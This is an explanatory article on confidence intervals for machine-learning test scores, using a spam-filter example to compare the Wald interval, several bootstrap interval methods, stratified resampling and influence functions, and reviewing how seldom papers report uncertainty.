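# Confidence intervals for machine-learning evaluation metrics: the bootstrap and influence functions

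## What a test score estimates and what a confidence interval claims

In machine learning, an evaluation metric is a number that summarizes how well a model performs on test cases with known answers. The most familiar is accuracy, the share of cases the model gets right. Test cases are nearly always a sample from something larger, so the score depends partly on which cases were drawn. A spam filter that gets 90% of 200 messages right might have got 87% or 93% of a different 200. A confidence interval is a range around the score that shows how much of this variation to expect. A simple textbook formula gives the range for accuracy. Many other metrics have no such formula, or only an awkward one, so statisticians use two general methods. The bootstrap recomputes the metric on many resampled copies of the test set and measures the spread of the results. The influence-function method approximates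 the metric by a sum of per-case contributions and calculates the variance from those. Both methods treat the test score as an estimate of how the model would perform on the larger population of cases.

### The score as an estimate

A test case is a pair (X, Y), where X is a message and Y is its correct label (1 for spam, 0 for anything else). The model f predicts the label f(X). Testers usually assume that the n test cases are independent draws from one population with probability distribution P. A metric is a rule T that turns a distribution into a number. The estimand is θ = T(P), the population value the tester wants to know.

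The tester cannot compute T(P) because P is unknown, but does have the empirical distribution P̂, which gives each of the n observed cases probability 1/n. Applying T to P̂ gives the plug-in estimate, θ̂ = T(P̂), which is the number papers report. For accuracy, T(P) is the probability that f(X) = Y, and the plug-in estimate is the fraction of test cases where the two agree. This fraction is the mean of an indicator that equals 1 for a correct case and 0 for a wrong one, as André, Heitz and colleagues note in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026). The notation is more general than accuracy requires, but it is useful for metrics that are not simple averages.

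Suppose the spam filter gives these results on its 200 messages:

| | Filter predicts spam | Filter predicts not spam | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 32 (true positives) | 8 (false negatives) | 40 |
| Not spam | 12 (false positives) | 148 (true negatives) | 160 |
| Total | 44 | 156 | 200 |

The common classification metrics all come from these four counts.

| Metric | Population quantity | Plug-in estimate |
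|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of messages the filter labels correctly | 180/200 = 0.900 |
| Error rate | Share it labels wrongly | 20/200 = 0.100 |
| Recall | Share of spam that it flags | 32/40 = 0.800 |
| Precision | Share of flagged messages that are spam | 32/44 = 0.727 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 64/84 = 0.762 |

Accuracy is a poor guide when one class is rare. On this test set, a filter that never flagged anything would still score 160/200, or 0.80. People who work with rare categories therefore tend to report precision and recall, and F1 when they want a single figure. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives. True negatives don't affect it. F1 also doesn't show which kind of error is more common, since swapping precision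 and recall leaves it unchanged. A filter with precision 0.80 and recall 0.727 would get the same 0.762.

Risk generalizes the error rate. A loss function measures how bad a prediction is, given the right answer. The risk is the expected loss over the population, and its plug-in estimate is the average loss on the test set. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. If the filter outputs a probability of spam, squared loss is a natural choice. A spam message then has a loss of 0.01 if the filter gives it probability 0.9, and 0.49 if the filter gives it probability 0.3.

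Accuracy, error rate and risk are averages over all n cases, which makes their sampling behaviour easy to work out. Precision and recall are averages over a subset whose size changes from sample to sample (this draw had 40 spam messages, but another might have 33). F1 is a ratio of counts that vary together.

### Which population

The assumption of independent draws fits most benchmarks poorly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for large language models. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks drew any items at random from a defined space of tasks. Another 12.3% relied entirely on whatever datasets were at hand, and a further 27.0% did so in part. In one of the paper's examples, questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators contain numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a score on them predicts performance on larger numbers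 poorly. An interval around that score might be narrow and correct for exam questions but still far from the accuracy on arithmetic in general.

Even with good sampling, an accuracy score can estimate two different quantities. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because a language model may answer the same question differently on another run. Generalized accuracy is also uncertain because the questions are only a sample, so its intervals are wider. The usual calculation, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by √n, is valid for generalized accuracy but gives wider intervals than necessary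 for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark even when there is only weak evidence that they differ on the wider population.

In a middle case, the target is a finite set of cases and the tester has scored only some of them. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a set of recommendations on using language models to screen abstracts for literature reviews, considers a team that tests a model on a random sample of abstracts before using it on the rest. It recommends resampling without replacement to get the interval for the full set. This accounts for the abstracts already scored. If the team scores 200 of 1,000 abstracts, only 800 remain unknown, and the standard error is multiplied by √(800/999), about 0.89. If it scores all 1,000, no sampling error is left. From here on, unless stated otherwise, the estimand is the value in a large population from which the test cases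 are drawn independently.

### The textbook interval for accuracy

Let p be the population accuracy. Each test case contributes a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise, and such a draw has variance p(1 − p). Variances of independent draws add, so the number of correct cases has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the count by n divides its variance by n². The estimated accuracy p̂ therefore has variance p(1 − p)/n, and its standard error, the standard deviation of the estimate over repeated samples, is

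SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

When n is large, the central limit theorem makes p̂ approximately normal around p, and a normal variable falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre 95% of the time. Whenever p̂ lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, p also lies within 1.96 standard errors of p̂. That turns a statement about the estimate into a range for the unknown. One obstacle remains, which is that the standard error depends on p. The Wald interval simply puts p̂ in its place:

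p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

For the spam filter, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/200) = 0.0212 and the margin is 0.0416, so the interval runs from 0.858 to 0.942, a length of 0.083. Using the normal approximation and substituting p̂ for p both introduce error, and coverage can fall far below the nominal level for scores near 0 or 1 on small test sets.

The interval's length shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many cases. Here n counts only the cases that the metric is computed over. Recall is computed over the 40 spam messages, not all 200, so the same formula gives an interval of 0.676 to 0.924, three times as long as the one for accuracy. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, gives a similar example in which a recall of 0.88 has a Wald interval of 0.843 to 0.917 with 300 positive texts,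 and of 0.763 to 0.996 with 30. The interval for recall can therefore be wide even with a large test set, if the class of interest is rare in it. The formula does not apply to F1, because F1 is not a proportion of any fixed set of cases.

The standard deviation of the individual scores measures how much cases differ from one another. Dividing it by √n gives the standard error, which measures how precisely the test estimates the average. People often confuse the two. In the example, the standard deviation of the 200 zeros and ones is √0.09 = 0.3, and it would stay near 0.3 with 2,000 messages or 20,000, while the standard error would shrink.

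### What the 95% refers to

If 1,000 testers each collected 200 fresh messages from the same population, ran the same filter on them and computed a 95% Wald interval, about 950 of the intervals would contain p, provided the approximations hold. The share of intervals that contain p is the coverage, and 95% is its nominal value, the value the formula is designed to give. A confidence interval is a rule for producing ranges, and coverage is a property of that rule. André and colleagues stress that coverage is defined only for a series of intervals, not for a single one.

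The range 0.858 to 0.942 either contains the filter's true accuracy p or does not, and nobody can tell which from these data. To say that p has a 95% probability of lying in a particular range, one needs a Bayesian credible interval, which starts from a prior distribution over p. With a flat prior and these counts, that interval runs from about 0.85 to 0.93, so the practical difference here is small. The two intervals still have different meanings, and the difference matters more when data are scarce and the prior has more influence on the result.

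Fewer than 95% of future test scores should land inside the interval, because each new score has sampling error of its own. Expecting 95% is another common misreading. Under the same normal approximation, a new test of 200 messages has about an 83% chance of giving an accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of the old one. The interval also doesn't allow for mislabelled messages or for changes in spam next year.

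Coverage alone is a weak requirement, because the range from 0 to 1 always contains the true accuracy but is useless as an estimate. André and colleagues therefore judge a method first on whether its coverage is close to the nominal value, and then on how short its intervals are. A short interval with poor coverage is worse than a long one with good coverage, because it can make readers too confident in a number that may be wrong.

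### Scores, predictions and retraining

Much of the machine-learning literature on uncertainty is about the confidence a model assigns, or should assign, to a single output, such as a 0.97 probability that a particular message is spam. The interval from 0.858 to 0.942 is instead for the filter's accuracy over the whole population of messages. More test data would shorten the interval without making any prediction more certain. With a million test messages and the same accuracy, the interval would be about 0.001 long, and the filter would still misclassify one message in ten.

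The derivation also treats f as one trained model with frozen weights, as a hospital or company would deploy it. Retraining with another random seed or other training data would produce a different f with a different p. The model stays fixed until the section on training procedures, which covers this variation.

### How often papers report uncertainty

Arawjo (2026) introduces the software package evalstats in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, and complains that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics. The number comes from Bean and colleagues, who reported slightly more narrowly that 16.0% of their 445 articles "used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results". They started with 46,114 papers from six machine-learning and language-processing conferences, kept the 2,189 that matched their keywords, and narrowed those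 to 445 with a language-model screen and then 29 expert reviewers. The main worry about the 16% is that reviewers misclassified some articles, rather than sampling error, since the 445 are all the articles that passed. Two reviewers read the same paper in 46 cases, and their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.524 over 30 questions, which is only moderate. The review also stops at 2024 and misses benchmarks that companies release without peer review. The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, but it would have to be far too low for reporting to be common.

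Medical imaging has a similar record, despite the higher stakes. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) reviewed all 221 papers on image segmentation (outlining an organ or a tumour in a scan) at MICCAI 2023, a leading conference in the field. Of these, 54.8% reported no measure of variability, and only one gave a confidence interval. Some of the others gave a standard deviation, but 61.7% of those did not specify how they had computed it, so readers could not tell what variation it measured. Meanwhile, 83.3% of the papers claimed to beat the state of the art. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) extended the count to classification papers from the same conference. Again, more than half reported no uncertainty. Among the papers that did report some, 12% of classification papers and 1% of segmentation papers gave confidence intervals.

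Christodoulou and colleagues also estimated the missing 95% intervals for 77 papers. They modelled the standard deviation of the Dice coefficient, a measure of overlap between the predicted and the true region, as a function of its mean, and checked the model against 56 past competitions. The median interval for the top method was 0.03 wide. The median gap between the top method and the runner-up was 0.01, and in 64.9% of the papers the runner-up's mean fell inside the winner's interval. Researchers were therefore drawing conclusions from differences smaller than the uncertainty in either score. The winners may still have been better, because two methods scored on the same images call for a paired comparison.

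Prestigious journals do not do much better. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,875 model-comparison studies from journals with an impact factor of at least 15 and found that 54% did not clearly apply a test or report a confidence interval. Anglin informally searched for psychology articles that used language models and reported precision, recall or F1, and found that fewer than half gave a standard error or an interval.

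According to André and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration requires confidence intervals from companies that submit AI-enabled medical devices for approval. Arawjo cites recent guidance in which NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute also ask evaluators of AI systems to report them. Evaluators who follow this guidance still have to choose a method, and Arawjo finds that almost none of the tools for small-scale evaluations quantify uncertainty.

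## Bootstrap resampling of a test set

There is no textbook formula for a confidence interval around the spam filter's F1 of 0.762. With a thousand test sets of 200 messages each, a tester could compute F1 on every set and measure the spread directly. Most testers have only one test set and can't afford to collect another, so the bootstrap draws the extra sets from that one.

### The sample in place of the population

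*Bootstrap Methods* (Efron, 1979) introduced the bootstrap as a way to estimate the sampling distribution of a quantity that depends on both the data and the unknown population distribution P, such as the error θ̂ − θ of a test score. The method replaces P with the empirical distribution P̂ and finds the quantity's sampling distribution under P̂.

In this substitute problem, the population is the 200 observed messages, each with probability 1/200, so the filter's true F1 is known to be 0.762. A new test set is 200 draws from this population with replacement, and the error of its score θ* is θ* − 0.762. The bootstrap assumes that θ* varies around θ̂ in roughly the way that θ̂ varies around θ. The answer would be exact if P̂ equaled P, and it usually improves with n because P̂ gets closer to P.

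The Wald interval replaces the unknown p with p̂, and the bootstrap extends this substitution to the whole distribution, replacing it with P̂. For accuracy, the two methods give the same standard error. Each draw from P̂ is a correctly labelled message with probability 0.9, so the number correct in a resample follows a binomial distribution with n = 200 and p = 0.9. The standard deviation of the resampled accuracy is therefore again 0.0212. Efron used a population of zeros and ones as the simplest example of the method.

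The replicates centre on θ̂, not θ, so averaging them does not give a better score. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, points out that the average only adds random noise to the original estimate, and that if the estimate is biased, the average has about double the bias. The resamples also contain only messages from the original sample, so if none of the 200 is in Portuguese, the interval cannot reflect how the filter handles Portuguese messages.

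### The algorithm

For a trained model with frozen weights, the procedure is:

1. Run the model once on the n test cases and save each case's correct label together with the model's prediction.
2. Draw n cases at random with replacement, keeping every label with its prediction.
3. Compute the metric on this resample. The result is one bootstrap replicate, θ*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B replicates.
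5. Take the standard deviation of the B replicates. This is the bootstrap standard error.

A resample of the spam data leaves out about 73 of the 200 messages on average and includes some others more than once. One resample might contain 35 true positives, 6 false negatives, 10 false positives and 149 true negatives, which gives an F1 of 70/86 = 0.814, while another might give 0.72. Over many resamples, the standard deviation of F1 approaches about 0.053, two and a half times the standard error of accuracy. The tester needed no new formula for this, and the same code would work for precision or a weighted loss.

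In his 1979 paper, Efron lists three ways to carry out the bootstrap, which are exact calculation, simulation, and approximation by a Taylor series. Exact calculation works for accuracy because the number of correct predictions in a resample follows a binomial distribution. It is impractical for most metrics because n cases can produce nⁿ ordered resamples. People normally use "the bootstrap" to mean the simulation method.

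### How many resamples

A simulated bootstrap has simulation error because it uses only B of the possible resamples, and sampling error because the test set has only n cases from a much larger population. Raising B reduces only the simulation error.

If the replicates are roughly normal, simulation gives the estimated standard error a relative error of about 1/√(2B), which is 5% for B = 200, 2.2% for B = 1,000 and 0.7% for B = 10,000. The error from the data is much larger. If the filter's score on its 200 messages had been at either end of the Wald interval, 0.858 or 0.942, the estimated standard error would have been 0.0247 or 0.0165 instead of 0.0212. More resamples reduce the simulation error but not the error from the data.

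Interval limits need more resamples than standard errors do, because the limits depend on the tails of the bootstrap distribution. With B = 1,000, the simulated 2.5% quantile could easily fall anywhere between the true 1.5% and 3.5% quantiles. With B = 10,000, that range narrows to between the true 2.2% and 2.8% quantiles.

Recommendations for the number of bootstrap replicates differ by a factor of five or more. DiCiccio and Efron (1996), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, consider about 200 enough for a standard error and about 2,000 enough for confidence limits. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 for routine work and calculates that about 15,000 are necessary for a 95% chance that the tail probability at a percentile limit is between 2.25% and 2.75% when the target is 2.5%. Computers had become faster by the time Hesterberg wrote, but the criteria also differ. DiCiccio and Efron compare simulation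 noise with the sampling error in the data, and by that standard a little more noise hardly matters. Hesterberg treats the data as given and argues that two people who analyse the same data should not get noticeably different answers.

A small number of resamples, B, does little harm to coverage on average, because some intervals come out too long and others too short. Hesterberg compares this to tossing a coin to choose between a 96% and a 94% interval. Since a test-set replicate usually takes a fraction of a millisecond to compute, there is little reason to use a small B. The Python library SciPy uses 9,999 resamples by default. André and colleagues explain that with a number like 9,999, the usual quantiles fall exactly on a replicate, so the software does not have to average two neighbouring replicates.

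The tester can also change the resample size to plan the next evaluation. Drawing resamples of 800 messages from the original 200 gives a rough estimate of the standard error on a test set of 800 (for accuracy it halves, to 0.0106). Hesterberg recommends this for planning only. A confidence interval computed from these resamples would be too narrow, because the tester has labelled only 200 messages.

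### From replicates to an interval

Five methods for turning replicates into an interval are in common use. The formulas below give 95% intervals. SE is the bootstrap standard error, and q(α) is the α quantile of the replicates, meaning that a fraction α of them are at or below it.

**Normal.** The simplest interval puts the bootstrap standard error into the usual formula:

θ̂ ± 1.96 SE.

It is symmetric by construction and works well when the replicates look normal and their spread does not depend on the true value.

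**Percentile.** This interval is the middle 95% of the replicates:

q(0.025) to q(0.975).

For the filter's accuracy, the binomial distribution gives the quantiles without simulation. The 2.5% quantile is 0.855, because 1.6% of replicates are at or below 0.850 and 2.7% are at or below 0.855. The 97.5% quantile is 0.940, because 96.8% are at or below 0.935 and 98.3% are at or below 0.940. The percentile interval is therefore 0.855 to 0.940.

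**Basic.** The basic interval, also known as the reverse percentile interval, starts from the error instead of the score. It assumes that θ̂ − θ has the same distribution as θ* − θ̂. With 95% probability, then, θ̂ − θ lies between q(0.025) − θ̂ and q(0.975) − θ̂. Solving for θ gives

2θ̂ − q(0.975) to 2θ̂ − q(0.025).

The upper quantile of the replicates sets the lower limit of the basic interval. If the estimate can overshoot by a lot, the true value may be far below it, so a long upper tail in the replicates makes the interval extend further below the estimate. The basic interval is the percentile interval reflected about θ̂. For accuracy, the percentile interval extends 0.045 below the estimate of 0.900 and 0.040 above it, so the basic interval extends 0.040 below and 0.045 above, from 0.860 to 0.945.

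**Studentized.** This interval, also called the bootstrap-t, divides each replicate's error by a standard error computed on the same resample:

t* = (θ* − θ̂)/SE*.

The limits use the quantiles of t*, which replace the ±1.96 of the normal formula:

θ̂ − t*(0.975) × SE to θ̂ − t*(0.025) × SE.

For accuracy, SE* is √(θ*(1 − θ*)/n), and the two quantiles are −1.81 and 2.38. If a metric has no formula for SE*, the standard solution is to bootstrap each resample, as *Bootstrap confidence intervals* (Justus, Rodrigues and Sousa, 2024) describes. The studentized interval then takes far more computation than the others.

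**BCa.** The initials stand for "bias-corrected and accelerated". The BCa interval uses quantiles of the ordinary replicates, as the percentile interval does, but at adjusted levels:

q(α₁) to q(α₂), where

α₁ = Φ(z₀ + (z₀ − 1.96)/(1 − a(z₀ − 1.96))),

α₂ = Φ(z₀ + (z₀ + 1.96)/(1 − a(z₀ + 1.96))).

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. If z₀ and a are both zero, the levels are 2.5% and 97.5%, so the BCa interval is the same as the percentile interval.

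The bias correction z₀ comes from the share of replicates below the estimate: z₀ = Φ⁻¹(share). If half of them are below θ̂, then z₀ = 0. The acceleration a measures how fast the standard error changes as the true value changes. To estimate it, the tester removes one case at a time, recomputes the metric to get θ̂₍ᵢ₎, subtracts each result from the average of all n of them to get dᵢ, and computes

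a = Σdᵢ³ / (6(Σdᵢ²)^(3/2)).

For an average, such as accuracy, the acceleration a equals the skewness of the individual scores divided by 6√n. The filter's scores are 180 ones and 20 zeros, which have a skewness of −2.67, so a = −0.031. The minus sign means that the standard error falls as accuracy rises. The leave-one-out method fails for medians, because removing one case can produce at most three different values.

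The five intervals for the filter's accuracy, computed from the exact binomial distribution, are close but not identical:

| Interval | Lower limit | Upper limit | Standard errors from lower limit to 0.900 | Standard errors from 0.900 to upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.858 | 0.942 | 1.69 | 2.51 |
| Percentile | 0.855 | 0.940 | 1.81 | 2.38 |
| Basic | 0.860 | 0.945 | 1.63 | 2.79 |
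| Studentized | 0.849 | 0.938 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| BCa | 0.850 | 0.935 | 1.98 | 2.01 |

The last two columns use the standard error that the filter would have if its true accuracy were equal to each limit. They give a rough test of whether the limits are in the right place, since a 95% interval should exclude a value of p once the observed score is more than about 1.96 of that value's standard errors away. A filter with a true accuracy of 0.945 would have a standard error of only 0.016, so a score of 0.900 would be 2.8 standard errors too low. The basic interval includes 0.945, so its upper limit is too high. Its lower limit of 0.860 is also too high, because a filter with that accuracy could easily score 0.900.

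The basic interval is inaccurate here because the distribution of θ̂ − θ depends on θ. The bootstrap gives the distribution of the error for a filter whose true accuracy is 0.900, and the basic interval applies it unchanged to filters with true accuracies of 0.86 and 0.945. Hesterberg sees some value in teaching the basic interval but advises against using it in practice. The basic interval does well when the estimate is biased by a constant amount and the spread stays the same. The percentile interval does badly in that case because its limits include the bias twice, once from the estimate and once from the resampling.

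When the metric is accuracy, the BCa interval also depends on how ties are counted. To compute z₀, DiCiccio and Efron count the replicates strictly below θ̂, while André and colleagues count those below or equal to it. The two counts agree for a continuous metric. In the spam example, however, 9.4% of the replicates tie with θ̂ at exactly 0.900. Excluding the ties gives an interval of 0.845 to 0.930, and including them gives 0.860 to 0.940. The table counts half of them. The lower limit changes by 0.015, which is as large as the differences between methods, so testers who use BCa on a small test set should check how their software handles ties.

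### Changing the scale

Some metrics express the same information on different scales. The Jaccard index, or intersection over union, is TP/(TP + FP + FN), which equals F1/(2 − F1). The filter's Jaccard index is 32/52 = 0.615. An interval for F1 should convert into the interval for the Jaccard index, and vice versa.

When an increasing function converts one metric to another, applying it to the endpoints of a percentile interval gives the percentile interval for the new metric. The function leaves the replicates in the same order, so the replicate at the 2.5% position comes from the same resample on either scale. The filter's percentile interval is about 0.649 to 0.854 for F1, which converts to its percentile interval for the Jaccard index, about 0.480 to 0.745. BCa intervals also convert this way, but normal intervals don't. The normal interval for F1 is 0.659 to 0.865, which converts to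 a Jaccard index of 0.491 to 0.762, but the normal interval computed directly for the Jaccard index is 0.482 to 0.749.

The choice of scale for a normal interval can change a conclusion. Hesterberg compares rates of cardiovascular disease in people with high and low blood pressure, where the ratio of the two rates is about 2.1. A normal interval for the ratio runs from 0.89 to 3.31, which includes 1 (no difference). A normal interval for the logarithm of the ratio, converted back, runs from about 1.25 to 3.51, which excludes 1, so an analyst could pick the scale that gave the better-looking result. The percentile interval is 1.31 to 3.70 on both scales. The same choice of scale comes up whenever a paper reports the ratio of two models' error rates.

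Invariance also explains why the percentile interval works, even though its definition has no obvious connection to coverage. Suppose there is some scale on which the estimate is normal, centred on the true value, with a constant standard error. On that scale the normal interval is correct, and it coincides with the middle 95% of the replicates. Converting back gives the percentile interval on the original scale. The tester can compute this interval without knowing what the special scale is, whereas the normal interval is justified only if the estimate meets these conditions on the original scale.

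BCa relaxes the assumption further. DiCiccio and Efron suppose that on some scale φ the estimate φ̂ is normal with mean φ − z₀σ and standard deviation σ = 1 + aφ. This allows for a bias and for a standard error that changes with the true value, and the adjusted levels α₁ and α₂ are the ones that give correct limits under this model. In their example, the acceleration is a = 0.105, so the standard error at a point 1.645 standard errors above the estimate is 17% larger than at the estimate. Measured with this larger standard error, the point is only 1.40 standard errors away, so a 90% interval has to extend further. The example concerns 20 patients, and its 90% interval uses the 15.7% and 99.5% quantiles of the replicates in place of the 5% and 95% quantiles. For the spam filter the levels are 1.6% and 96.3%.

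Percentile and BCa limits also stay within the metric's range, since every limit is the score of some resample. The normal and basic intervals can extend beyond it. If the filter had classified 198 of 200 messages correctly, both of those intervals would have had an upper limit slightly above 1.

### How fast the coverage error shrinks

None of these intervals has exactly 95% coverage at a finite test-set size n. The coverage error approaches zero as n grows, at a theoretical rate that depends on whether the error is measured at each endpoint separately or for the whole interval.

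The upper limit of a 95% interval should be above θ in 97.5% of repeated samples. For the normal, percentile and basic intervals, the actual share differs from 97.5% by an amount proportional to 1/√n, which is called first-order accuracy. For the studentized and BCa intervals, the difference is proportional to 1/n, which is called second-order accuracy. Reducing the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many cases at the first-order rate and 10 times as many at the second-order rate. DiCiccio and Efron credit Peter Hall with the first proof, in 1988, that BCa intervals are second-order accurate.

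For all five methods, the coverage error of the two-sided interval is typically proportional to 1/n, a result that André and colleagues take from Hall's 1992 book on the bootstrap. The 1/√n errors cancel because skewness in the data shifts both limits in the same direction, so the interval misses more often on one side and less often on the other by nearly the same amount. Total coverage can therefore be 95% even when the interval misses 4% of the time on one side and 1% on the other. Hesterberg does not accept this as a correct 95% interval, because practical conclusions nearly always have a direction. For example, a hospital checking whether a model's sensitivity could be below 0.85 cares only about the lower limit.

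For an average, the percentile interval makes about a third of the shift needed to correct for skewness. Let κ be the skewness of the individual scores divided by 6√n. Hesterberg shows that the centre of the percentile interval is about 2.84κ standard errors from the estimate, while a second-order accurate interval shifts by 8.68κ standard errors. For the filter's accuracy, κ is −0.031, so the percentile interval shifts down by 0.002 when it should shift down by 0.006. The normal interval does not shift, and the basic interval shifts up.

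These results assume that the metric is a smooth function of averages. Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 all qualify, but they are computed from counts, which change in steps. One step in accuracy is 1/n and the standard error is proportional to 1/√n, so a step is a noticeable fraction of a standard error on a small test set. Coverage therefore jumps up and down a little as n or p changes, which the smooth rates do not capture.

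A faster rate also doesn't guarantee better coverage at a particular n. DiCiccio and Efron's strongest example for BCa is the correlation between two blood-cell counts in the 20 patients, which is 0.723. If the data are bivariate normal, an exact 90% interval exists and runs from 0.47 to 0.86. BCa gives the same limits to two decimals when the resamples are drawn from a fitted normal distribution, while the normal interval runs from 0.55 to 0.90. Without the normality assumption, BCa gives 0.55 to 0.85, and there is no exact interval to compare it with. DiCiccio and Efron concede that BCa's small-sample advantage has been less striking in such nonparametric problems. Test-set evaluation is nearly always nonparametric, so BCa's match with the exact interval is weak evidence for preferring it on 20 test cases.

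With few cases, two smaller effects make intervals too short. The bootstrap standard error of an average divides by n where the usual formula divides by n − 1, which makes it too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n). The percentile interval also makes no allowance for error in the estimated spread, which is the purpose of Student's t distribution in classical intervals. For 10 normally distributed losses, these effects raise the miss rate on each side from 2.5% to 4.8%. Hesterberg's remedy, the expanded percentile interval, takes quantiles further out, at level

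α′ = Φ(−√(n/(n − 1)) × t),

where t is the 97.5% quantile of Student's distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, and at 1 − α′ on the other side. The lower level is 0.86% for n = 10 and 2.26% for n = 80. By n = 200 it is 2.4%, and the correction hardly matters. It is meant for averages of continuous losses. For accuracy, the value of p fixes the variance, so there is no separate spread to estimate.

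### Copying the sampling design

Drawing all n cases from one pool mimics collecting n messages at random from the mail stream. The number of spam messages, 40 in the example, is then a matter of chance and varies between resamples. For many test sets, however, the class counts are fixed in advance. A team may decide to collect 40 spam messages and 160 legitimate ones, or 500 scans with a tumour and 500 without. Another test set collected the same way would have the same class counts, so the resamples should have them too. The stratified bootstrap keeps the counts fixed by resampling each class separately. In the spam example, it draws with replacement 40 times from the spam messages and 160 times from the legitimate ones, then computes the metric on the combined sample.

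Efron's 1979 paper already contains it in the form of a two-sample bootstrap, with an application to classifier error rates. The data there are separate samples from two classes, and each bootstrap sample draws from the two independently. (Efron also refitted the classifier on every resample, which a tester of a frozen model does not do.)

The choice between simple and stratified resampling matters more for some metrics than for others. The standard error of the filter's accuracy barely changes, from 0.0212 with simple resampling to 0.0209 with stratified resampling, but that of its precision falls from about 0.068 to about 0.058. Precision depends heavily on the amount of spam in the test set, which stratified resampling holds fixed. If a team fixed the class counts when it built the test set, simple resampling would make its interval for precision about 17% too long. Stratified resampling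 would make the interval too short for a team that sampled the mail stream at random, because it would leave out the variation in the amount of spam.

Fixing the class counts also changes the estimand. If the team chose a test set with 20% spam for convenience and real mail is 50% spam, the stratified interval for precision applies to a population with 20% spam. Recall does not have this problem because it is computed only from spam messages.

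Hesterberg adds an exception to the rule that resampling should copy the original sampling design. When an analyst compares two groups, the resamples should keep the observed group sizes even if the original sampling could have produced others, because those sizes are known and affect how precise the comparison is. By that argument, a tester might stratify by class even after random sampling. This is reasonable for a question about the two classes separately, such as the gap between the error rates on spam and on legitimate mail, but harder to defend for precision or F1, where the class share is part of what the metric measures. Stratifying also prevents resamples from missing a rare class entirely. If only 3 of 200 cases are positive, about 5% of simple resamples contain no positives, and recall is then undefined.

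Bootstrap standard errors can be much too small when strata are very small, even if the total sample is large, because the factor √((n − 1)/n) applies to each stratum separately. Hesterberg ran a bootstrap course for the UK's Department of Work and Pensions, which wanted to bootstrap a survey of welfare cheating with two people in each stratum. The bootstrap standard error would have been too small by a factor of √(1/2), or about 29%. A benchmark with two or three items in each of hundreds of categories would have the same problem if the tester stratified by category.

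The tester should resample whatever units the original sampling drew independently, and stratification is one case of this rule. When questions come in groups that share a passage, for example, the tester should resample whole groups.

### Computing cost

The model runs once, however many resamples there are. Per-case scores, such as the overlap between a predicted and a true tumour outline, also need computing only once. Each of the B resamples then requires only one evaluation of the metric on stored numbers. DiCiccio and Efron estimated in 1996 that bootstrap intervals took about 1,000 times as much computation as standard ones, which was a serious objection then.

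André and colleagues timed the calculation of accuracy and AUC on 9,999 resamples, using unoptimized code on one core of an M1 MacBook Air. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. It takes longer to calculate than accuracy because it requires sorting the scores.

| Test cases | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
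| 1,000 | 4.7 seconds | 23 seconds |
| 10,000 | 8.9 seconds | 1 minute |
| 100,000 | 48 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 6.6 minutes | 2.4 hours |

Few machine-learning test sets have as many as a million cases. Bootstrapping most smaller ones takes less time than running the model, so computing time is no longer a good reason to leave out a confidence interval.

BCa and studentized intervals can take longer to compute than these timings suggest. BCa needs n extra evaluations of the metric to estimate the acceleration. These take little time for 1,000 cases, but for AUC on 100,000 cases they would add well over an hour to the 10 minutes in the table unless the software uses a shortcut. A studentized interval needs a second layer of resampling if there is no formula for SE*. With 10,000 outer resamples and 200 inner ones for each, the tester computes the metric about two million times,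 which increases the time for AUC on 1,000 cases from 23 seconds to about 77 minutes.

The bootstrap can be much faster for metrics that depend only on the four counts in the confusion matrix, such as accuracy, precision, recall and F1. Instead of drawing 200 messages, the program can draw the four counts directly from a multinomial distribution with probabilities 0.16, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.74. The replicates have exactly the same distribution as those from resampling messages, and the running time barely grows with n.

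Hesterberg describes a method from Google for bootstrapping data too large for one machine. The number of times a given case appears in a resample is binomial with mean 1, which is approximately Poisson with mean 1 when n is large. Each machine can therefore generate a Poisson weight for each of its own cases and add up the weighted counts without coordinating with the other machines. Google's version derives the random numbers from a user's cookie, so a user whose searches are spread over many machines gets the same weight on all of them.

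## Influence functions: variance without resampling

The bootstrap measures the spread of a score by recomputing it thousands of times. An influence function shows how much each test case pushes the score up or down, and a tester can calculate the spread directly from those contributions. For the spam filter's F1, this takes four numbers, one each for true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. The resulting standard error is 0.0517, close to the bootstrap's 0.053. Deriving the four numbers takes some calculus, but the result has no simulation error.

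### Moving a little weight to one case

Take a small fraction t of the probability away from every part of the population distribution P and put it on a single case z. The new distribution is (1 − t)P + tδ, where δ gives case z probability 1. The influence function is the rate at which the metric T starts to change:

φ(z) = the derivative of T((1 − t)P + tδ) with respect to t, at t = 0.

A positive value means that more cases like z would raise the score.

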